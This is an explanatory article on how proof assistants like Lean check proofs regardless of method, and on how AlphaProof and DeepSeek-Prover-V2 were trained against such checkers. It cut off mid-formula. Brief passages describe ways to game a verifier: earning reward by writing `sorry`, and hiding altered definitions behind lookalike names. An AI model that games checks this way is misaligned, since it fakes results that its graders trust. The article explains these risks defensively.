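# Proof assistants as checkers indifferent to proof method

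## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Most of the AI systems discussed below use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Rocq (formerly Coq) is older and rests on a similar logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants when an argument is too long or intricate for referees to vouch for, and engineers use them to prove that programs do what they should. More recently, AI laboratories have started using them to train models, which write proofs and learn from whether the proof assistant accepts them.

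A program that grades answers normally contains its author's idea of a right answer, such as a stored solution, a set of software tests or a rubric. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's proof-finding system AlphaProof, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain that graders of models that reason in ordinary language usually check the final answer against a known solution, or use another system that nobody can fully trust to compare the steps with a reference proof. Either way, somebody must already have solved the problem, and a correct but unfamiliar argument may lose marks. A model that learns from such verdicts could well inherit the limits of whoever wrote the answer key. A proof assistant has no answer key, but the way it checks proofs determines whether a model trained on its verdicts escapes the limits of the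 model's makers, and what those verdicts still depend on.

### One small theorem

Take the claim that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean it reads:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

This line is the formal statement, the proposition that a proof has to establish. `Prop` is Lean's name for propositions, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

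Lean and Rocq both build on type theory, in which every object has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". In these systems a proposition is a type and its proofs are the objects of that type, an idea known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q, while a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The proposition `False` is a type with no objects, if the logic is consistent. The tutorial suggests that readers who find the correspondence metaphysically suspect can treat it as a coding trick that gives each true proposition a type with one object and each false proposition an empty type.

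To prove the theorem, then, one has to exhibit a function that takes a proof of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p. Here is one:

```
fun (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

This is a proof term, the complete formal object that the machine checks. It takes a pair `h`, extracts the two halves, and puts them together in the opposite order. A programmer would write nearly the same code to swap the two entries of a pair of numbers.

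People rarely write proof terms by hand for anything longer. They use tactics, which are commands that build part of a proof term:

```
intro h
apply And.intro
exact And.right h
exact And.left h
```

The first command assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption `h`, which leaves q ∧ p to prove. The second splits that goal into two, q and then p, and the last two commands each prove one of them. From these commands, Lean assembles the function shown above. Lean's tutorial also uses another route, a tactic called `cases`, which splits the assumption into its two halves at the start and produces a somewhat different term for the same theorem.

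Some tactics automate far more of a proof than these. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) gives the example of proving that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. The whole proof is one call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, with the hints that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The tactic finds the algebra that leads from the hints to the conclusion.

The last step is the same for every proof script. A component called the elaborator translates the user's terse notation into Lean's bare core language, and the result goes to the kernel, the small program that decides whether Lean accepts a proof. For `and_swap`, the kernel computes types from the inside out, without referring to the tactics. The argument `h` has type p ∧ q. `And.right` turns an object of type p ∧ q into one of type q, so `And.right h` has type q, and likewise `And.left h` has type p. `And.intro` combines the two, in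 that order, into an object of type q ∧ p. The whole function therefore has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which is the formal statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the halves had been in the original order, the function would have had type p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected it as a proof of this theorem.

### Axioms, holes and the library

An axiom is a proposition that the system takes as given. In terms of types, declaring an axiom means asserting that an object of some type exists without constructing it. Lean lets users add axioms, and a bad one makes any result that depends on it unreliable. For example, the tutorial declares an axiom of type `False` and derives 1 = 0 from it. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms: `propext`, which makes equivalent propositions equal; `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice; and `Quot.sound`, which governs quotients (the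 result of treating related objects as one).

The word `sorry` marks an unfinished proof in Lean and closes any goal, so an author can outline a long argument, check whether the parts would fit together, and fill the gaps later. Lean prints a warning and fills each gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`. A theorem can look finished while a lemma it uses still has a gap, and Lean's reference manual notes that the editor's blue check marks appear even then. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through its lemmas, and *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community guide for authors, recommends it for finding such gaps. Anyone who grades machine-written proofs also needs a check like this, because otherwise a model could earn full marks by writing `sorry`.

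Almost nobody starts a formal proof from the axioms. Mathlib, the community library for Lean, supplies definitions and theorems to build on. By July 2026 it held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors, according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Formal statements usually use Mathlib's terms, so what they mean depends on how Mathlib defines those terms. Some of the definitions can surprise a newcomer. Division must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines x/0 as 0, and the logarithm of 0 is also 0. A statement that looks right can therefore mean something unintended in such cases.

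### The de Bruijn criterion

The elaborator, tactics and editor make up a large, changing body of code, and code of that size has bugs. The remedy goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who conceived Automath in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked. Automath's ideas led Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet to the calculus of constructions, from which the logics of Rocq and Lean descend.

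De Bruijn observed that a program that only verifies proofs can be very short, however long the proof, because it only has to check that each step follows one of a small number of rules. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk turned this into a standard called the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant satisfies if a small independent program can check its proofs. Someone who doubts the original system then doesn't have to trust it, and can run a checker they have written or at least read.

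The criterion divides the software into a part that finds proofs and a part that users have to trust. Rocq's manual says that users can install outside plugins with complicated tactics without worrying about bugs in those tactics, because the kernel checks what they produce. Lean's manual says the same about Lean's own tactics. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time by producing a term that the kernel rejects, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel also has a fault, as kernels occasionally do. The same is true of a language model that writes proofs, however unreliable it is.

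The lecture on auto-formalization puts Lean's kernel at around two thousand lines and Mathlib at more than two million. Lean's developers wrote the kernel in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself. The programmer ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?* that a kernel mainly needs representations for expressions and declarations, and routines for inferring types and for deciding when two expressions are equal by definition. Writing one is "not an afternoon project", but a determined amateur can do it.

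Isabelle and HOL reach a similar goal with a different design, which comes from a 1970s system called LCF. Its creator, Robin Milner, had trouble fitting whole proofs into the memory available at the time. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that he solved this by throwing away the steps and keeping only the theorems. The programming language guarantees that an object of type "theorem" can be created only by applying a rule of logic to axioms or existing theorems. Because the steps are discarded, a second program has no proof term to check, and a sceptic has to trust the kernel that applied the rules. In both designs, the high-level script has no bearing on whether the proof is accepted, which Paulson somewhat regrets. He wants scripts that people can read, partly because a readable proof may expose a wrong definition when its steps don't go as expected.

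All of this depends on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. Barendregt and Wiedijk note that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof, but a program can decide whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement. Lean is a slight exception, because no program can settle in every case whether two expressions in its logic are equal by definition. Its kernel therefore tests for a narrower relation. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) discusses examples of terms that are correct in theory but fail this test. Such cases are very rare in practice, and they lead the kernel to reject a valid proof, not to accept an invalid one.

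### Learning from accept and reject

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A verification reward depends on whether the proof assistant accepts the model's proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used about the simplest version possible, a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 if not. In each round, their model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and the training procedure compared the candidates for each problem with one another. If all 32 fail or all 32 succeed, their scores are the same and the comparison favors none of them, so the team picked problems that were hard for the model but within its reach.

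AlphaProof works one tactic at a time. It takes the current goals and assumptions, proposes a tactic, and gets the result from Lean, repeating this until it has a proof or runs out of time. Its designers deduct one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs; this preference is not part of Lean. Ren and colleagues also added a second reward early in their model's training, which penalised a proof whose structure strayed from the plan the model had written beforehand. These systems may therefore not learn from the checker's verdict alone.

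Training of this kind uses up formal statements faster than people can write them. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained person needs about 15 minutes to formalize a contest problem and half as long to review one. At that pace, formalizing a million problems would take about 250,000 hours, not counting review. Laboratories therefore use autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into formal statements or proofs. According to *FormalProofBench* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2022 that large language models can do this. Hubert and colleagues used a model to turn roughly a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones.

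Lean can check a formal proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. When Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026, it followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, and Lean could reject any wrong step. The lecture on auto-formalization gives an example of a mistranslated statement, in which someone wants to say that every prime above 2 is odd but instead writes that p is odd if p is prime and p = 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem holds trivially, and Lean accepts the proof. That proof doesn't help anyone who wants to know about primes, but the error may do little harm in training. Hubert and colleagues argue that a mistranslated problem is still a definite formal problem, which AlphaProof can practise on by proving or disproving it.

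Researchers mostly test provers (AI systems that search for formal proofs) on collections of formal statements. Zheng and colleagues' miniF2F has 488, all formalized by hand, half for testing and half for validation. They come from the American school competitions AMC and AIME, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a set of contest problems called MATH, and course material. Most are in algebra and number theory, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in most proof assistants at the time. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) has 371 examples from undergraduate mathematics, mainly from popular textbooks on subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology. Each example pairs a Lean statement with the same theorem and its proof in ordinary English, so researchers can use it to test translation as well as proving.

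PutnamBench formalizes problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It had 658 Lean problems when Ren and colleagues used it in 2025 and 672 in 2026. Their own benchmark, ProverBench, has 325 problems, 15 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and 310 from textbooks and tutorials.

Even careful manual work on such a collection requires deciding what to ask. In many olympiad problems, the contestant must find all numbers with a certain property, whereas a proof assistant needs a definite proposition. Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote the answer into the formal statement, so the prover only has to show that it is correct. They acknowledge that this is sometimes much easier than the problem the contestants faced.

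## The logical argument that method does not matter

Lean's kernel applies one test to every theorem it receives. Write Γ for the environment (the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems that Lean has already recorded), S for the formal statement and t for the proof term. The kernel accepts t as a proof of S if and only if it can establish

Γ ⊢ t : S

which reads "given Γ, the term t has type S". Technical accounts such as *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) keep the environment apart from the list of variables in play at some point inside a proof, and use Γ only for the variables. A finished theorem has no loose variables, so here Γ can stand for the environment alone.

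ammkrn's guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how the kernel applies the test. It first checks S itself: S must be a type, it must contain no loose variables, and the theorem's name must be new. It then works out the type of t and asks whether that type is equal to S by definition. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, a second checker for Lean, reduces the language to six kinds of expression: variables, universes (the types of types), constants, functions, applications of a function to an argument, and "for all" types. Each has its own rule. For an application, the kernel infers the function's type and checks that the argument has the type the function expects. For a constant, which is the name of something in Γ, it looks up the recorded type.

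None of these rules mentions a reference proof, a preferred style, or the person or program that produced t. The condition uses the word "can" because the kernel may fail to recognise some correct terms.

### Where other graders keep the right answer

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a student can show that n² + n is even for every natural number n. A final answer is easiest to grade automatically, so the teacher asks for the remainder when n² + n is divided by 2 and stores 0 as the correct answer. The stored answer is the only standard of correctness for this problem. If that answer is wrong, students who answer correctly lose the mark, and a student whose guess matches it gets the mark.

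A test suite for a program likewise stores a set of inputs and the outputs its author expects. A program that passes tests for every n up to 1,000 could still fail at 1,001. Answer matching and testing are both indifferent to method, since neither involves checking the reasoning, and they give no assurance that the reasoning was sound.

A rubric gives marks for reasoning, but only for reasoning its author anticipated. It might give one mark for splitting into even and odd n, and one for each case. A proof by induction matches no line of this rubric, so it earns nothing unless the marker can use judgment, and then the standard of correctness depends partly on the marker.

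The kernel checks every step, as a marker with a rubric would, but it has no expected route to compare the proof against. Its designers encoded their idea of correctness in the rules of inference, which are the same for every theorem. Everything specific to the problem is in S and the definitions it uses. This is why someone can write down S for an unsolved problem and still get a meaningful verdict on an attempted proof.

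### Three proofs of one statement

Here are three Lean proofs that n² + n is always even. In Mathlib, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r.

```
theorem even_by_cases (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with ⟨k, rfl⟩ | ⟨k, rfl⟩
  · exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + k, by ring⟩
  · exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + 3 * k + 1, by ring⟩

theorem even_by_induction (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
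  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ m ih =>
    rw [show (m + 1) ^ 2 + (m + 1) = (m ^ 2 + m) + 2 * (m + 1) by ring]
    exact ih.add (even_two_mul (m + 1))

theorem even_by_library (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  rw [show n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) by ring]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The proof by cases gives the required r explicitly. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 4k² + 2k, and half of that is 2k² + k. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 4k² + 6k + 2, and half of that is 2k² + 3k + 1. The tactic `ring` does the algebra. The proof by induction starts at n = 0, where n² + n is 0, which is even. Going from m to m + 1 adds 2(m + 1), so the result stays even. The last proof factors n² + n as n(n + 1) and uses a Mathlib theorem that the product of two consecutive numbers is even.

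Lean turns these scripts into three quite different terms. The term for the proof by cases applies the rule for reasoning from an "or" to the fact that n is even or odd. The induction uses a function called a recursor, which Lean generates from the definition of the natural numbers and which serves as the principle of induction. The library proof refers to a constant, and the kernel reads off the constant's type from Γ without reopening its proof, which it checked when the theorem entered the library. In all three cases the inferred type is "for every n, n² + n is even". That is S, so the kernel accepts. (The theorems have different names only because the kernel refuses to declare the same name twice.)

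A proof assistant is strict about everything except proof method. If the odd case used 2k instead of 3k, the proof would require 12 to equal 10 when k = 1, and no tactic could produce a term for that.

### Proof irrelevance

Lean also treats the three finished proofs as the same object. Under a rule called proof irrelevance, any two proofs of one proposition are equal by definition. ammkrn's guide gives the example of two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4. Lean therefore accepts this line, in which `rfl` claims that the two sides are equal by definition:

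```
example : even_by_cases = even_by_induction := rfl
```

So no later theorem can depend on which proof of an earlier one is in the library. Broekhoff gives an example where this is convenient, the type of numbers below 10. Each object of this type is a pair of a number and a proof that the number is below 10. Two pairs that both contain 5 are equal even if their proofs differ.

Rocq builds in proof irrelevance only for a separate class of propositions called `SProp`, which its manual still labels experimental. In the manual's example, an ordinary proposition called `Box` wraps one of these. Rocq does not treat two objects of `Box` as equal by definition, although a one-line proof shows that they are equal. For ordinary propositions, the wiki page *The Logic of Coq* explains that irrelevance follows from classical logic, or from the principle that equivalent propositions are equal. A Rocq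 user can assume either as an axiom. Without such an axiom, a fact about one proof of a theorem might not hold for another proof of it. Rocq's kernel would still accept versions of the three proofs above, because it too checks only whether the term has the right type.

### From indifference to "no ceiling on style"

Someone writing a kernel has to know the rules of inference, but not the proofs that people will later check with it. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, imagine someone handing a mathematician a Lean term whose type is the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The kernel, which contains nothing about twin primes, would check that term with the same code it uses for a proof about n² + n.

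The inference from here to the claim that a checker sets no ceiling on the style of proofs has five steps:

1. The kernel accepts t as a proof of S exactly when it can establish Γ ⊢ t : S.
2. The rules for establishing this refer only to the form of the expressions and the contents of Γ.
3. So if someone writes a correct argument as a term that the kernel can process, the kernel accepts it, whether or not anyone has argued that way before.
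4. Every correct mathematical argument has such a term.
5. So the checker does not hold a prover to any list of methods.

Step 1 assumes a kernel without faults, but real kernels have occasionally accepted wrong proofs. A patient reader can confirm step 2 by reading the kernel's source code. The conclusion depends mostly on step 4, which is false if taken literally, because some arguments use principles that Γ lacks and others produce terms too large to check. A weaker version is defensible if it covers only arguments that start from the axioms in Γ and produce terms small enough for the machine to check.

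Bresolin and Mamino prove a theorem that makes the weaker version more precise. They show that Lean can prove a sentence of second-order arithmetic if and only if it can be proved from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist). Second-order arithmetic is a language for talking about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. It can express the twin prime conjecture and a good deal of analysis, but it cannot talk about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers. Earlier work had shown only that the two systems are equiconsistent, a much weaker relation which means that if one is free of contradiction then so is the other. ZFC is also equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", which looks false, and a proof that relied on that axiom would not persuade anyone.

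This theorem is about which sentences have proofs, so two systems could satisfy it and still prove the same sentences by different arguments. But Bresolin and Mamino's proof of it also shows that a set theorist's argument has a counterpart in Lean, though a clumsy one. To get from set theory to Lean, they use a model of set theory that Benjamin Werner built inside type theory in 1997. A set-theoretic proof goes through in that model, and a further argument, which they formalized in Lean, carries the conclusion over to Lean's own natural numbers.

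Step 5 also applies only to the checker. A model can't earn a reward for an unfamiliar argument it never attempts, and its training data or a second reward may well discourage it from attempting one.

### Axioms and incompleteness

The choice of axioms is the clearest case in which a checker restricts method. Classical mathematicians use the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false. Constructive mathematicians do not use it, and they want a proof that something exists to provide a way of finding it. Lean derives excluded middle from its axiom of choice, which yields an object of any type known to be nonempty. If the person running the checker forbids that axiom, the checker rejects proofs that show something exists only by refuting the claim that it does not. Some theorems then cannot be proved, and others need a new proof.

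A proof's dependence on axioms is sometimes easy to remove. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual defines a function that returns the next odd number together with a proof that the result is odd. The proof splits on whether the input is odd, and it depends on all three standard axioms because the tactic that does the splitting relies on excluded middle. Computing the remainder on division by 2 would avoid this, since it determines whether any given number is odd.

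Allowing all three axioms rules out no ordinary mathematics, but it does rule out at least one style of reasoning from computer science, which relies on a principle the chapter describes called parametricity. If a function takes a list with entries of any type, returns a list of the same type and cannot inspect the entries, it can only rearrange, drop or repeat them. Applying a rule g to every entry therefore gives the same result whether it happens before or after the function runs. Philip Wadler showed in 1989 how to derive many such facts from a function's type alone. The general principle is false in Lean because classical logic allows a function that returns the empty list if the type of the entries is the natural numbers and leaves the list unchanged otherwise. Adding parametricity as an axiom would therefore make it possible to derive a contradiction. A prover can still prove the property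 for a particular function from its definition, but this takes more work.

A prover usually can't avoid such limits by adding axioms, because a sensible grader fixes which axioms are allowed. Otherwise the prover could add S itself as an axiom.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. For example, Carneiro points out that Lean cannot prove its own soundness outright. This limit is the same for every proof method, since a statement with no proof has none in any style. It also applies to human mathematicians who accept the same axioms. Stronger axioms would settle some of the undecided statements, but adding them changes Γ, so the question becomes what can be proved from a different set of axioms.

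### Time, memory and equalities the kernel misses

A proof can be correct and still take too long to check. Carneiro notes that some terms would keep Lean's kernel computing forever, which is one reason the kernel has timeouts and depth limits. His own checker stops after 1,000 nested calls to its main routines, which is enough to check all of Mathlib.

These limits affect some methods more than others. In a proof by reflection, the author proves that an algorithm gives correct answers and then has the kernel run it, instead of writing out the steps. Carneiro expects such proofs to be the most likely to hit depth limits, but they are fairly rare, in part because the kernel does not run them very efficiently. A prover can often find a check that takes less computation. To show that a large number is composite, for example, it can give the kernel two factors to multiply instead of making the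 kernel search for them.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic also allows compiled code to do the calculation. The manual uses it to prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The result then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so Lean records an extra axiom, and a grader that permits only the three standard axioms will reject the proof.

The remaining gap between "correct" and "accepted" comes from the kernel's test for equality by definition. Rute (2022), in *What is the subject reduction debate?*, asked what this gap amounts to in practice, and Carneiro replied with a worked example. It has a function `my_rec` that takes a number-like object x and a proof h that no infinite chain descends from x. The function always returns 1, but the kernel can compute this only when it can see how the proof was put together. Let `inv h` be the same fact repackaged so that its outermost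 layer is visible. The kernel then gives these verdicts on equality by definition:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `my_rec x (inv h) = 1` | accepted |
| `my_rec x (inv h) = my_rec x h` | accepted, by proof irrelevance |
| `my_rec x h = 1` | rejected |

The rejected claim follows from the two accepted equalities. But when the kernel checks it on its own, the computation gets stuck because h is a variable with no structure to take apart. A prover can work around this by stating the two accepted equalities as separate steps and chaining them. The gap therefore affects how the prover has to write the proof, but here it does not rule out any method or theorem.

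Rute thought that one can always prove such an equality another way. Patrick Massot, a mathematician in the same discussion, said that nobody had seen the problem outside examples built to exhibit it. But Carneiro had come close to it a few times in all his work with Lean. He found slowness much more common than outright rejection. The kernel may confirm x = y and y = z quickly but take far too long to check x = z.

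A better kernel would remove only part of this defect. Carneiro returned to the question when Vergo (2025), in *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, proposed to formalize a proof that no program can decide every case of Lean type checking. Carneiro said that Lean is undecidable for the "wrong" reasons, since Rocq is very similar and its type checking is decidable. But any workable type system rejects some expressions that are correct in substance. He gave the example of an expression that is a piece of text if the Riemann hypothesis holds and a number otherwise. Lean will not accept it as text, whether or not the hypothesis is true, because the checker does not search for a proof. Similarly, if Lean cannot determine that a recursive definition terminates, the author has to prove it, and checking that proof is routine. In general, the prover has to supply whatever the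 kernel does not work out by itself.

Developers can remove some gaps of this kind from a kernel, as Rocq's developers did. For *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2024), Sozeau, Forster and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Rocq's kernel language. They proved it sound and complete with respect to a formal specification, where complete means that it accepts every term the specification allows. In the process they found correct terms that the official kernel rejected, and their work led to a fix in version 8.14.

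### Concepts missing from the library

Lean's logic allows new concepts, but someone has to define them. Hubert and colleagues left Olympiad geometry out of AlphaProof's main benchmarks because of limitations in Mathlib. If S uses a concept that has not been defined, a prover cannot attempt the problem until a person, or a program whose work a person checks, writes the definition. The prover cannot add the definition within a proof, because S must be stated before the proof begins.

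If the concept would only help with the proof, the prover can define it and prove the lemmas it needs. But an argument that takes two lines in a well-developed part of Mathlib may need hundreds elsewhere, so a prover with limited time has a reason to prefer methods that the library already supports. The kernel accepts any valid proof, regardless of method. Still, Mathlib's contributors have some influence on which methods are practical, because they decide what to formalize first. This may be the closest thing to a limit on style that remains once the standard axioms are in place, and it loosens as the library grows.

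### What the condition leaves to people

The kernel checks some parts of the formula Γ ⊢ t : S more thoroughly than others. It checks t completely but takes S as given. It has also checked the proofs of all the earlier theorems in Γ, so nobody needs to reread them. For a definition in Γ, it checks only that the definition is well typed and has the type its author declared. For an axiom, it checks only that the axiom is a well-formed type.

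Suppose someone defined "even" by requiring a rational number r with n = r + r, where Mathlib requires a natural number. The definition is well-formed, but every natural number satisfies it. For example, 7 is "even" because 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. The kernel would accept error-free proofs that n² + n and n² + n + 1 are both "even" in this sense.

Lean's manual accordingly separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output, it recommends that a person write S in a separate trusted file. A tool called `comparator` then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The tool would not catch a mistake in the trusted file, so if there is any doubt about the meaning, the manual advises readers to examine S and every definition it refers to, especially custom notation and type classes, which Lean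 uses to determine what a symbol such as + means for the objects at hand.

With a large library this can be a lot of reading, and ammkrn's guide describes how a dishonest author could exploit that. The author might redefine a basic notion deep in a chain of dependencies, where a referee is unlikely to look, or give an altered definition a name spelled with lookalike characters. A correct kernel accepts proofs about the altered notion because their conclusions follow from Γ.

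## What training against a proof checker has shown

Lean's kernel does not restrict which methods a prover uses, but the prover's training might. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both learned from whether Lean accepted their proofs. They also learned from human proofs, and their designers added preferences of their own. Newer provers have outperformed both, but the published accounts of how these two were trained are detailed enough to trace where each influence on method entered.

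### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind had a working AlphaProof by July 2024, in time for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and published a full account in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof's core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

Hubert and colleagues first trained it to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematics. They kept Lean code out of this material, so the network could not memorise formal proofs of the test problems there. Next it learned to imitate people. The human-written proofs in Mathlib yielded about 300,000 examples, each pairing the state of a proof with the tactic its author used next. This stage was cheap, at about 10 TPU days. (A TPU is Google's chip for machine learning,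 and a TPU day is one chip running for one day.)

The next step was to collect problems for training the network. Specialists formalized about 2,500 by hand, and the team used these to start training a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a translator. The translator produced the roughly 80 million formal statements mentioned earlier, with several versions of each problem. In a test on 50 representative Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly at the first attempt. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

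In the main training loop, a scheduling program picked a statement and decided at random whether the network should try to prove it or disprove it. False statements could be useful too, because disproving a statement means proving its negation. The scheduler favoured statements that the network solved only some of the time. Each statement started with a limit of 250 search steps, which grew by 17% for every recent failure, up to 16,000 steps. When Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on it, learning to predict each tactic and the number of tactics remaining. The team discarded failed attempts. The loop ran for about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

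Each attempt was a tree search, a technique DeepMind had used in AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go. The root of the tree is the theorem, and each branch is a tactic that leads to a new state. At a new state the network draws six tactics, Lean runs them, and the search drops any that fail. To choose which branch to follow from a state s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

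Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is higher when the proof seems to need fewer further tactics. π is the probability the network gave the tactic. N(s) counts the tactics the search has followed from this state, and N(s, a) counts how often it has followed this one, so the second term is larger for tactics it has followed less often. c(s) sets the weight given to exploration, and the constant τ controls how much the network's probabilities matter. If a tactic splits the goal into several, all need proofs, and the search prioritizes the one that looks hardest.

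During the main loop, AlphaProof's scores on problems outside its training data rose steadily from the level it had reached through imitation. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more steps. This is good evidence that a model can learn much from having Lean check its proofs that it could not learn by copying Mathlib.

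### Practising on variants of one problem

If a long search failed, AlphaProof could go back into training for that one problem. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. It then used the promising ones to write more, for up to 15 rounds. For the theorem that n² + n is always even, a variant might be the same claim for odd n only, or the claim that n² + 3n is even. Each hard problem had hundreds of thousands of variants by the end. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on them and on the original problem, as in the main loop. Nobody needed to know how to solve the variants, or even which were true, because Lean could check any proofs and disproofs the copy found.

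The table gives the share of problems solved at each level of computation, averaged per problem. The two largest budgets include training on variants.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

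The team used its own corrected version of miniF2F, so AlphaProof's scores on it are not strictly comparable with other provers'. The 258 IMO problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam set has 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

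For the 2024 Olympiad, the team froze the system before the problems came out. Experts then formalized the five non-geometry problems by hand, and problem 5 alone took more than a day. Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. After two to three days of training on variants of each problem, AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, the last of which only five human contestants had solved. It failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave AlphaProof's three proofs full marks. The combined total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, although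 the computation took far longer than contestants are allowed.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and its planned lemmas

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its prover in April 2025, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that could plan a proof but struggled to complete one in Lean. They had it reason about a theorem in ordinary language and then write a Lean outline of intermediate claims, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of each proof. A smaller prover then tried to prove each claim, using the earlier ones. If it proved them all, the pieces formed a complete proof of a theorem that the smaller prover might never have proved in one go. The team paired hundreds of these proofs with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and trained the new model on them.

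Reinforcement learning came next, with the reward of 1 or 0 described earlier. One of the finished model's proofs, for a 1992 Olympiad problem, shows the style it learned. The problem is to find all integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The model first wrote a plan to show that p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4. Its final proof contains these bounds, uses them to show that the quotient can only be 1, 2 or 3, and works through each case.

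The large version solved 61.9% of miniF2F's test problems in a single attempt, 82.4% within 32 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. It solved 37.1% of the test half of ProofNet within 1,024 attempts. Ren and colleagues first reported solving 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems, but some of those proofs turned out to be invalid. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) lists the corrected count of 47.

The team also compared its prover with DeepSeek-V3 on 15 AIME problems, though the two had different tasks. The prover was given the answers and had to prove them, which it did for 6 problems. DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers but not justify them, and it got 8 right by majority vote over 16 tries.

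### Where preferences about method come in

AlphaProof's penalty of one point per tactic does not rule out long proofs. In the search formula, Q equals 0.99^(n − 1) if the goal seems to need n more tactics, so it is 1 for a single tactic and about 0.61 for fifty. Q never falls to zero, but the search may run out of steps before it finishes a long proof.

The penalty also counts tactics and not ideas. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad takes positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1 and asks for a proof that

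(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1

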